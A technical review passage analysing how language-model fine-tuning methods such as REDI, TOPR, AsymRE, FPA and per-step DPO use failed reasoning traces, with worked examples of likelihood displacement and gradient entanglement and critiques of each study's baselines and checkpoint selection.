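Three epochs of SFT make a weak baseline because accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Training for five epochs raised the average by 3.9 points to 45.8% without using any failed traces. Adding the REDI stage to this stronger model raised it another 3.7 points, to 49.5%. This gain is a fairer estimate of the second stage's contribution than the 6.4 points in the table, and is a little over half as large.

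Five epochs of SFT took about 104 GPU-hours, while three epochs of SFT followed by one of REDI took about 97 and scored 2.5 points higher, at 48.3%. With these data and a fixed amount of compute, it was better to finish training with REDI than with more SFT.

Xu and colleagues say SFT is limited because its accuracy plateaus at around five epochs. But they lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, which flattens the accuracy curve whether or not the model could learn more from the data. A longer SFT run might therefore close some of the remaining gap.

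The second stage also trains on correct traces, so some of its gain may come from them rather than from the failed traces. A control run with α = 0 is missing. In the closest run, with α = 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near its starting level. Accuracy peaked at about 79.8% with α = 0.5 and higher with α = 0.8. This suggests that the failed traces produced most of the gain, at least at the second stage's learning rate of 10⁻⁶. That rate is a fiftieth of the first stage's peak rate, so even useful SFT would have had little effect. A better control would continue SFT on the same 53,000 correct traces with a learning rate tuned for it.

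It is also unclear what the model learned from the failed traces. Its answers to AIME problems became somewhat shorter during REDI training. If some of the SFT model's answers ran past the limit of 32,768 tokens, part of the improvement may come from more answers finishing within the limit. Counting unfinished answers before and after the second stage would show whether this happened.

REDI did not raise pass@1 by narrowing the range of solutions. Starting from five epochs of SFT, it raised average pass@16 from 71.9% to 75.0%. Solving three more AIME problems accounts for most of that increase, and in the run that started from three epochs, pass@16 on AMC23 fell from 86.7% to 81.9%. These results are good evidence that REDI did not greatly reduce variety, but weak evidence that it increased variety.

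### Collapse at α = 1

With α = 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model learned quickly and reached about 80.8% on MATH-500, but its accuracy then collapsed as the log-probabilities of both correct and failed traces dropped sharply. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty on failed traces, which can also lower the probability of similar correct ones. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the model avoided the collapse but peaked lower than at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the setting in the table.

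With α = 0.8, the model could train at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ without collapsing. The log-probabilities of correct and failed traces both still fell throughout training, but slowly, and accuracy improved. The ratio between the two terms mattered more than how strongly training pushed down the failed traces. A run with α = 0.5 and twice the learning rate pushed them down harder, but its best accuracy was lower.

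Xu and colleagues prove that REDI training converges to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but the proof relies on the loss having a minimum. The loss has no minimum when α is above zero, so the proof does not explain why training is stable at α = 0.8. The evidence for this stability comes from single-epoch runs in which the learning rate falls to zero.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Xu and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint, and they monitored runs on MATH-500, which is also one of the five test sets. Reporting the best checkpoint favours any method that peaks and then collapses, because the score comes from before the collapse. Both SimPO runs collapsed, including the one that produced the 81.1% in the table. Training with those settings for the full epoch and keeping the final model would give a much worse result.

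Selecting checkpoints on MATH-500 can also favour those that happen to suit its 500 problems. This does not explain REDI's gain over five epochs of SFT, which was 2.7 points on MATH-500 and averaged 4.0 points on the other four benchmarks. A cleaner design would choose checkpoints on held-out training problems and also report the final checkpoint.

### Why SimPO works here and fails on Countdown

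SimPO scored 81.1% on MATH-500 in this experiment and 0.0% on Countdown in Ni and colleagues' experiment, which differed from this one in several ways.

| | MATH-500 run | Countdown run |
|---|---|---|
| Probable starting point | 1.5B model after three epochs of SFT | 7B base model |
| Accuracy at the start | 76.7% | 6.2% |
| β and γ | 2 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Gap at which the margin is met, γ/β | 0.5 | 5 |
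| Typical trace | Long, free-form solution | Short solution in a fixed format |

The main cause is probably the starting model. The pipeline in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting* fine-tunes the base model directly, and I assume that the SimPO run did the same. The base model rarely solves Countdown problems. SimPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two traces, which the model can do while making both less likely, so it gives little help to a model that has yet to learn the task. On MATH-500, SimPO started from a model already trained with SFT and added 4.4 points. CPO-SimPO, which adds an SFT term, reached 50.6% accuracy in the same Countdown experiment, which fits this explanation.

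The values of β and γ probably made things worse. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, w barely changes as the gap grows, as the earlier table shows. SimPO with these settings is almost the symmetric loss, whose updates stay near full strength and whose training collapses if the learning rate is too high. But a low β is not enough to cause failure. Lin and colleagues also used β = 0.1, but they ran SimPO after a round of SFT, and it gained 2.4 points on MATH-500. The symmetric loss also did well when training started from an SFT checkpoint with a careful learning rate.

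The task may explain why the score fell all the way to zero. A Countdown solution must use the given numbers and reach the target exactly, so a model that loses the format or garbles one step fails the problem. The base model scored 6.2%, so the model lost an ability during training that it already had. Running SimPO on Countdown from both the base model and an SFT checkpoint, with both settings of β and γ, would separate these causes in four runs.

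### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the basic algorithm for following the policy gradient. With rewards of +1 and −1 on a fixed set of traces, it is the symmetric loss without the averaging over tokens. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* introduces TOPR, a version that gives correct and failed traces different weights. If μ is the model that wrote the traces, TOPR moves the parameters in the direction

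E[1(correct) ∇log π(y|x) − 1(failed) min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1) ∇log π(y|x)]

where the average is over traces from μ, and 1(·) is 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise. A correct trace always has weight 1, as in SFT. A failed trace starts with weight 1 when the model trains on its own samples, and loses weight as training makes it less likely. If its log-probability has dropped by 5, its weight is e⁻⁵, or 0.007.

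The reasons for the asymmetry differ for correct and failed traces. Standard off-policy corrections weight every trace by π/μ. A correct trace that the model now rarely writes would then get a tiny weight, just when training on it matters most. For a failed trace, the shrinking weight keeps the penalty from growing without limit. When π/μ is below 1, the penalty is proportional to the trace's probability rather than its logarithm, and a probability cannot fall below zero.

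*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also proves that any fixed minimum weight on failed traces leaves the objective unbounded. REDI's α is such a minimum, so lowering it from 1 to 0.8 slows the problem without removing it.

TOPR's protection depends on trace length. In a 1,000-token trace, an average drop of 0.005 in log-probability per token lowers the total by 5, which is enough to switch off the penalty. TOPR's experiments used traces of at most 512 tokens, while REDI's used traces of up to 19,000. On traces that long, TOPR might stop learning from a failure almost immediately.

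In these experiments, Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each MATH problem, then trained on them for one epoch. With plain REINFORCE, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's answers lacked the phrase that marks the final answer. DPO and training on the correct traces alone, which is equivalent to SFT, were both stable but performed much worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's pass@1.

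This comparison is more informative about unpaired data than REDI's, because TOPR used all the sampled traces, including failures on problems with no correct trace. TOPR increased the number of correct answers mainly on test questions where the model had produced few or no correct answers. Some of the gain came from formatting. TOPR was the only one of the four methods that substantially reduced the share of answers without the required phrase, and a model can learn to include that phrase from failed traces without learning any mathematics.

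### How much weight the failures should get

TOPR worked best when correct traces carried 10–20% of the total weight, and accuracy fell markedly once they carried more than half. Subtracting a constant c, called a baseline, from every reward adjusts this share without changing the data. Correct traces then have weight 1 − c and failed ones 1 + c. In the four-problem batch, 37.5% of the traces are correct. A baseline of 0.41 gives each correct trace a weight of 0.59 and each failed one 1.41, so the correct traces carry 20% of the total weight.

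REDI's best setting, α = 0.8, looks very different, with 56% of the weight on correct traces. The two findings are compatible because TOPR's weights are only starting values. Its penalty on each failure fades as the model learns to avoid that failure, so a large initial weight does limited harm. REDI's penalty never fades, so it has to be smaller from the start. The source of the failures may also matter, since TOPR's came from the model itself and show errors it makes, while REDI's came from a teacher.

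Choosing which traces to train on can work better than changing the baseline. One variant of TOPR sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with random failures. Over repeated rounds on GSM8K, it reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct traces were scarce.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE and the critical baseline

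Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the baseline on its own, without TOPR's fading weights. Their objective, AsymRE, is

J(θ) = E[(r(x, y) − V) log π(y|x)], with traces from μ

With rewards of 1 and 0, V = 0 gives SFT on the correct traces and V = 1 trains only on failures. Arnal and colleagues argue that V should be low for off-policy data, because a model has less to learn from mistakes it would not have made itself.

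They prove that μ's average reward is a critical value for V in a simplified setting, where the model has a separate adjustable score for each possible trace. When V is below this average, the upward weights outweigh the downward ones, and training settles on a policy at least as good as μ. When V is at or above it, the policy usually collapses onto a single trace, which may be incorrect if V is above the average.

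Suppose μ solves a problem 37.5% of the time, using three correct solutions with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 2.5%. After training with V = 0, the model chooses them 67%, 27% and 7% of the time. With V = 0.25, the shares are 95%, 5% and 0%, and at V = 0.375 the model uses only the first solution. Giving failures more weight therefore reduces variety even before V reaches the critical point. In a language model, which uses the same parameters for every problem, that loss can hurt accuracy on new problems.

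The theory suggests why REDI becomes unstable near α = 1. With one correct and one failed trace per problem, the upward weight exceeds the downward weight only if α is below 1, so the symmetric loss is exactly at the critical point. This comparison ignores trace length and the parameters that problems share. The loss does not formally need matched pairs, but they ensure that every problem has more upward than downward weight when α is below 1. With unpaired data, problem C has only downward weights whatever the value of α. No experiment has yet tested REDI on such data.

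For language models, Arnal and colleagues set V for each problem to the average reward of its eight samples plus a shift δ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1, and refreshed the samples every 250 steps. All seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, whereas runs with δ = −0.1 were much more stable. Accuracy tended to improve as δ approached zero from below, so the best value of δ is close to the point of collapse. In the same setup, AsymRE with δ = −0.1 learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher accuracy.

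*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both point out that lowering the baseline with a negative δ amounts to adding SFT on everything the older model wrote, right or wrong. This keeps the model near its earlier behaviour, partly by training it to imitate mistakes. With δ = −0.1, each correct trace from problem B has a weight of 1.35 and each failed one −0.65. On problem C, all eight failures have a weight of +0.1, so AsymRE slightly raises their probability.

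*ASymPO* (2026) describes another source of instability. Each weight multiplies a log-probability, so the contributions of correct and failed traces to the loss may not cancel even when their weights sum to zero. With δ = 0, each of the three correct traces on problem B has a weight of 1.25 and each of the five failed ones has a weight of −0.75, so the totals are 3.75 and −3.75. If the failed traces have twice the average negative log-probability per token of the correct ones, their contribution to the loss is twice as large in magnitude.

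*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared AsymRE with GRPO on outdated samples and found a smaller and less consistent advantage for AsymRE. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE scored 9 points higher on MATH-500 but 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on all three sets of AIME and AMC competition problems.

### A margin between group averages

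Another way to stop the penalty is to switch it off once the two kinds of trace are far enough apart. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, does this with the average log-probability per token of all correct traces for a problem, ℓ₊, and of all failed ones, ℓ₋:

L_margin = max(0, m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋))

When ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ is below the margin m, the update has the same form as the symmetric loss's update. Above the margin, the loss is zero and the problem does not affect the update. If ℓ₊ is −0.3, ℓ₋ is −0.5 and m is 1, the loss is 0.8. The loss uses all eight traces from problem B without forming pairs, but it needs at least one correct and one failed trace for every problem, so it cannot use A or C.

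Korman added this loss to SFT on correct traces to train an "inverse" model, which writes the reasoning between a given problem and its answer. With SFT alone, the model tended to ignore the answer. With the margin loss, it became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones on Countdown. On problems where the 32 solutions included both right and wrong ones, it picked a right one 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the difference between the two methods was only about one point, which is within the noise.

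These results show that the margin loss can teach a model to separate correct from failed traces, but not that it improves problem solving, because Korman never applied it to the solver. Korman trained the solver with GRPO and then with SFT on correct traces from the inverse model, the solver itself or both. Applying the margin loss directly to a solver and comparing it with REDI would show whether a stopping point makes the penalty safe at higher learning rates.

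## Why penalising failed traces can weaken correct ones

Several of the losses described so far made correct traces less likely, the opposite of their purpose. DPO did so on UltraInteract, and during REDI training the log-probabilities of correct and failed traces fell together. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The choice of a single next word shows how penalising one option can make another less likely.

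### A penalty on one word can lower another

Suppose a model is partway through an algebra problem and gives "expand" a probability of 0.90 as the next word, "factor" 0.09 and "divide" 0.01. A failed trace contains "divide" at this point, while "factor" would have led to the right answer. One unit step of gradient ascent on the failed trace's loss subtracts 0.99 from the logit of "divide" and raises the logit of every other word by that word's probability.

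| Next word | Probability before | Change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expand | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| factor | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.0425 | 0.007 |
| divide | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.00003 |

The step slightly raises the logit of "factor", but its probability more than halves because the logit of "expand" rises ten times as much. For a small step, an unpenalised word gains probability only if its probability is above Σp² − q, where the sum runs over all the words and q is the probability of the penalised word. Here the threshold is 0.81, so only "expand" gains. If the penalised word is the most probable one, the threshold is zero or lower and every other word gains. The harm therefore comes from penalising words that already have a low probability.

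Ren and Sutherland (2024) called this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which restates their analysis, uses it to explain why DPO degrades more on off-policy data. Failed traces from another model contain many words the trained model would rarely choose. The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both preferred and rejected replies before DPO, so that the rejected ones start out less unlikely. If SFT left "expand" with a probability of 0.60, "factor" with 0.10 and "divide" with 0.30, one step penalising "divide" would lower "factor" only to 0.08.

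*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent shrinks a model's errors fastest in the directions of highest curvature, so reversing the sign of the update makes errors grow fastest in those directions. The paper proposes an optimiser that computes each gradient after nudging the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, which its theory predicts will weaken the effect.

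The size of the penalty also affects how much correct traces weaken. Unlikelihood fine-tuning would give "divide" a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1, so "factor" would fall only from 0.090 to 0.089.

Raising the right word at the same point also prevents the squeeze. If a correct trace has "factor" here and training raises it with the same weight as the penalty, the two updates leave the logit of "expand" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.78 for "expand", 0.21 for "factor" and 0.003 for "divide". Unpaired data may not contain such a trace. The model never solves problem C, so every update on it is a penalty, and penalising rare mistakes can make the model's most likely wrong approach even more likely.

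### Words with similar representations

A real model can't adjust each logit separately. It computes a hidden vector h at each position, and the logit of a word z is the inner product of h with that word's vector, W_z. Training the model to prefer y⁺ over y⁻ moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻, which changes the logit of every word whose vector has a nonzero inner product with that difference.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction (0, −1). A unit move leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", then "No" falls to 0.75 and "Yes" rises to 0.24. The update depends only on how "No" and "Never" differ, because what they have in common cancels out.

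Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, which they fine-tuned on one-word answers and then trained with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

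For longer replies, they derived a score that predicts displacement. With H⁺ and H⁻ as the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected replies, it is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

They trained models on groups of 512 chat pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred replies fell. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the fall. Scores were often high when the rejected reply was longer, because nearly all the hidden vectors had positive inner products with each other.

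Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a very similar one. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate further.

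Displacement may often be harmless in mathematics, which these experiments did not cover. A problem usually has many correct traces, so probability can move from the ones in the training set to others that are just as good. REDI, for example, raised accuracy despite displacement. A fall in the log-probabilities of correct training traces is therefore a warning sign, but only an accuracy test can show whether it has made the model worse.

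### Gradient entanglement

Interference also occurs between whole traces. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call it gradient entanglement. (This team is separate from those behind rejection sampling fine-tuning and Eurus.) Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a correct and a failed trace. A small step that raises the correct trace with weight 1 and lowers the failed one with weight a changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

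Δ log π(y⁺|x) = ‖g⁺‖² − a g⁺·g⁻

Δ log π(y⁻|x) = g⁺·g⁻ − a ‖g⁻‖²

The inner product g⁺·g⁻ tends to be large when the traces share many tokens. Suppose g⁺ has length 2, g⁻ has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, so their inner product is 5.4. The table shows the result for four values of a.

| Weight a on the failed trace | Change for the correct trace | Change for the failed trace |
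|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| 0.67 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |

The gap between the two traces widens in every row. DPO's loss depends only on this gap, and DPO fixes a at 1. At a = 0.8, both traces become less likely, the correct one slowly, much as in REDI's best run. Adding an SFT term has the same effect as lowering a, and if the term is too strong, the failed trace also becomes more likely. Setting a to ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, here 0.67, always makes the correct trace more likely and the failed one less likely. Yuan and colleagues propose a loss based on this ratio, which requires computing the two gradients separately.

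The algebra also holds when the two traces answer different problems. Penalising a failed trace from one problem can lower the probability of a correct trace from another if their gradients overlap, so entanglement can affect unpaired losses too.

Yuan and colleagues also used a simplified model to work out where in a trace the harm occurs when a correct and a failed trace differ in one token. Before that token, the updates cancel. At that token, the right choice becomes more probable. After it, the two traces are identical again, but each token is usually less likely in the failed trace because it follows a mistake. If the next token has a probability of 0.95 after the right token and 0.80 after the wrong one, the correct trace pushes its logit up by 0.05 and the failed trace pushes it down by 0.20. Because the model represents the two contexts similarly, the larger downward push also lowers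 the token's probability in the correct trace, and a longer shared ending lowers the probability of the whole correct trace further.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits this account. They used DPO to train GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. The log-probability of the correct label rose when the answers were single words, but fell when the correct and incorrect answers shared words after the label. The fall was larger when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words around them pointed in similar directions.

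The success with one-word answers seems to conflict with the "No" and "Never" result. However, Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-word answers assumes that the hidden vectors stay fixed, which excludes the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe. "Positive" and "negative" are also opposites, so the preferred and penalised words have less in common than "No" and "Never" do.

### Entanglement on mathematics, and the Off-RL objective

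In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Oh, Choi and colleagues measured entanglement on reasoning traces. They trained a 1.5B model on film reviews with one-word labels, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on traces for MATH problems. The updates from preferred and rejected examples opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on the other two datasets. On MATH, failed traces also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones, which is the condition in the table above under which both traces become less likely. The MATH traces were also the longest examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of mathematics from that of length.

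Their starting point is an objective they call Off-RL, for offline reinforcement learning:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y) π(y|x)^(1/|y|)], with R = +1 for correct traces and −1 for failed ones

The geometric mean of the token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), lies between 0 and 1, so the objective is bounded, unlike REDI's. Its gradient gives each trace's ∇log π(y|x) a weight of

R π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / |y|

Off-RL's penalty on a failed trace fades very slowly as the trace becomes less likely. If a 500-token trace has a mean token probability of 0.9, its log-probability must fall by about 750 before the mean reaches 0.2. TOPR's penalty almost vanishes after a fall of 5. By the time Off-RL's penalty fades, it may have lowered the probability of many tokens that correct traces need. The factor that shrinks the penalty also weakens the upward push on any correct trace that entanglement has made less likely.

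### Weighting updates by a predicted future model

Oh and colleagues make the penalty fade earlier. Their method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), replaces the current probability in the weight with a prediction of what it will become later in training. To make the prediction, it assumes that each logit z will keep moving away from its value in the reference model, z_ref:

z_future = z + λ(z − z_ref)

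Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the probability of the one used by a failed trace has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. With λ = 2, the token contributes to the trace's weight as if its probability had already fallen to the predicted value of 0.44. If the probability of a token in a correct trace has instead risen from 0.90 to 0.95, the prediction is 0.99 and the trace's weight increases slightly. The current model still determines the direction of each update.

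The prediction is fairly accurate for Off-RL. Oh and colleagues used an Off-RL model at 5,000 steps to predict the model at 20,000 steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual models was 12.69 without extrapolation and 0.67 with λ = 2.

For the main comparison, each model wrote eight traces for each of 12,000 MATH training problems. Oh and colleagues dropped the problems on which all eight traces had the same label, so the experiment does not show how KTO, Off-RL and FPA handle problems like C.

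The table shows average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. DPO-Positive and RPO extend DPO with protection for the correct trace. A*-PO fits each trace's log-ratio to the trace's reward minus an estimate of the best value achievable on the problem. Oh and colleagues used an offline version of A*-PO.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
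| Untrained | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on correct traces | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| RPO | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| A*-PO | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Off-RL | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA has the best average on all three models, but its lead over SFT shrinks from 11.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base to 3.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.9 on Llama. KTO's lead shrinks from 5.4 points to less than 1.

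### Why the gain over SFT depends on the model

The starting models differ in how much training they have had. Qwen3-4B-Base is a general base model, and many of its failures probably have little to do with mathematics, such as answers in the wrong format. A penalty can remove these quickly. With FPA, Qwen's score on the easy problems of GSM8K rose from 75.5% to 91.6%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has already been instruction-tuned, and Oh and colleagues note that it is known to benefit less from further mathematical training. Its GSM8K score rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. Counting badly formatted answers before and after training would show how much of the difference between the models comes from formatting.

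The SFT baseline may also be weak. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Oh and colleagues report results across a range of settings for every baseline in the table except SFT, which they ran at a standard learning rate. A well-tuned SFT run might gain more than 2 points. But SFT on a model's own correct traces has limited room to help, because the model already writes such traces.

The contrastive losses are very sensitive to their settings. Doubling the learning rate cut DPO's average on Qwen3-4B-Base from 47.9% to 34.6% and Off-RL's from 46.3% to 36.8%. Their best settings are close to the point of collapse, so less careful tuning could easily produce a model that scores below SFT.

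Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. Over three training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA averaged 50.9%, DPO 47.0% and Off-RL 46.7%, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.0. FPA's average lead over Off-RL on this model is about 4 points, not the 5.5 in the table, which shows FPA's best run and Off-RL's worst. Oh and colleagues did not repeat the runs on the other two models. On Llama, FPA beat the untrained model by 1.2 points, about as much as FPA's scores varied between runs on Qwen3.

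### What produces FPA's advantage

Oh and colleagues tested parts of FPA separately on Qwen3-4B-Base, where Off-RL scored 46.3%. Using the predicted weights only for failed traces raised the score to 47.9%, and using them for both kinds of trace raised it to 51.8%. Using them only for correct traces lowered it to 18.6%. In that case, the penalty on failed traces was not reduced early, so the correct traces lost probability. The prediction extended this decline, which further weakened the training signal that raises their probability.

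FPA's brake on failed traces appears to be necessary, but on its own it produces only 1.6 of the 5.5 points gained. Most of the gain appears when the predicted weights also strengthen the correct traces. Oh and colleagues, however, attribute most of FPA's benefit to the brake.

Simpler remedies were less effective than FPA. Halving the penalty on all failed traces gave 45.1%, slightly below plain Off-RL, whereas REDI benefited from a milder reduction to 0.8. Adding a divergence penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, gave 48.4%. FPA was also more stable in long runs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed fairly steady, while Off-RL's dropped clearly after about 14,000 steps.

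### Coding results and the cost compared with GRPO

Programs that pass their tests also share much of their text with programs that fail. On three coding benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.0% untrained, 40.3% with DPO, 40.8% with Off-RL and 41.6% with FPA. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 23.3% untrained, 26.1% with DPO, 26.0% with Off-RL and 27.4% with FPA. FPA's lead over Off-RL on Qwen3 was similar over three runs (41.6% against 40.9%), but it is much smaller than on mathematics. Oh and colleagues did not run SFT on the coding data, so we cannot tell from these results what the failed programs add to training on the correct ones.

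FPA's main practical advantage over GRPO is that it generates its traces once. GRPO and its variant DAPO sample new traces throughout training. On two H200 GPUs, FPA brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 73% on MATH-500 in about three hours, including one hour of sampling, while DAPO took around 17 hours to reach the same accuracy. Oh and colleagues plot GRPO's accuracy against time and describe FPA's as comparable, but they give no final score for GRPO. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and it measures how long each method takes to reach a given accuracy, not the accuracy each could reach with a longer run.

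### Finding the harmful step

Training can penalise the step that caused the failure instead of weakening the penalty on the whole trace. This is called credit assignment. Step-KTO uses a larger model to judge each step, but sampling can also locate the mistake. The model writes several new endings from each point in a failed trace, and a verifier counts how many reach the right answer. If 60% succeed after step 3 but only 5% after step 4, step 4 has an advantage of −0.55 and is the step to penalise.

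Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) built training data this way in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. After SFT on these solutions, two 7B models each produced eight failed traces per problem. Setlur and colleagues judged each step by the best of five sampled endings, and cut the trace at the first step from which the model could not be expected to recover. They then trained with DPO on the written solution and the shortened failure, so training does not penalise the steps after the mistake, which may be sound in themselves.

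They also analyse an idealised version in which both halves of a pair share an opening and differ only in the next step. They prove that, if the steps are sampled suitably, DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning method that weights each step by its advantage.

This per-step DPO matched the accuracy of SFT on eight times as much synthetic data. The gain in accuracy was less than eightfold because SFT improved slowly with more data. SFT error on MATH fell roughly as D^−0.05, where D is the number of synthetic problems, so eight times the data cuts the error by about 10%, for example from 60% to 54%. On GSM8K, where the exponent was −0.15, the cut is about 27%. Part of the improvement doesn't require failed traces, since SFT on the model's own correct traces already had the same effect as doubling the data.

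The eightfold figure also leaves out the compute used for sampling. If each failed trace has eight steps and each step needs five endings, the eight traces for one problem require 320 endings. Setlur and colleagues measured efficiency per problem and did not compare the methods at equal compute.

### What careless negatives do

Setlur and colleagues' controls show that the choice of failed examples was essential. Standard DPO, which pairs a correct solution with a whole failed trace, did not improve on SFT and did worse as the number of problems grew. Tuning β did not fully prevent this. Choosing the most dissimilar pairs helped somewhat, but accuracy stayed below per-step DPO's. Standard DPO raised the chance of success only at steps that mattered little, while per-step DPO raised it at every step.

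The standard DPO pairs matched solutions by GPT-4 or Gemini with failures by a 7B model, so the model could learn to tell them apart by style instead of correctness, as in the multi-table study. Per-step DPO used the same written solutions, so style is unlikely to explain its advantage. But the style difference may help explain why standard DPO did so badly here, yet beat SFT by 7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, where the model had written both traces.

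When correct traces contain faulty steps, SFT trains the model to imitate them. Training with targeted failures can also undo this damage. Setlur and colleagues inserted faulty steps into correct traces, and a model trained on these traces did worse than the SFT model that had supplied the steps. Per-step DPO then raised its accuracy by more than 6 points.

The remedy, per-step DPO, works only if endings sampled after a faulty step tend to reach wrong answers. On a toy graph path-finding problem, it sharply reduced test error when it started from an early SFT checkpoint. It did no better than more SFT when it started from a checkpoint that had memorised the training set. The memorised shortcut led to right answers on the training problems, so the faulty step received a high value from the sampled endings.

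### Tokens that trigger failure

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, take credit assignment down to single tokens. They sample 64 endings after every token and look for sudden drops in the success rate. A token is a cliff if the drop satisfies

p̂_before − p̂_after > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. In one trace, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 after a single token. The standard error is 0.083, so the threshold is 0.24 and the token counts as a cliff.

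To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took failed traces and sampled new endings from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school problems, pass@1 was 60% without the cliff token and 23% with it. A cliff need not be the mistake itself. In the trace above, neither cliff was the arithmetic error, and the model later corrected that error. About a third of the traces with a cliff still ended in the right answer.

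Some of the cliffs are probably false alarms. If the true success rate stays at 50%, sampling noise alone passes the test about once in 360 tokens, and Ko and colleagues found only 709 cliffs in 1,610 traces. In correct traces by Qwen3-8B, removing the supposed cliff made almost no difference on the school problems (pass@1 was 72% without it and 73% with it), though this result comes from only two traces. Ko and colleagues used fresh samples to measure the effect on failed traces, and it was large, which shows that many of the cliffs are real.

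Cliff-DPO trains on cliffs by applying the DPO loss to one token at a time. It raises the probability of an alternative with a better success rate at the same point where it lowers that of the cliff token, which is what protected "factor" in the algebra example. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs. In an uncertain cliff, the token was the model's top choice but other tokens had a real chance of being sampled. In a sampled-off cliff, the model sampled a token that was not its top choice. cDPO weights the tokens of a failed trace using two extra models, one trained on correct traces and one on failed ones.

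| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K (%) | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 48.1 | 61.5 | 51.6 |
| DPO on whole traces | 83.2 | 47.6 | 63.0 | 52.6 |
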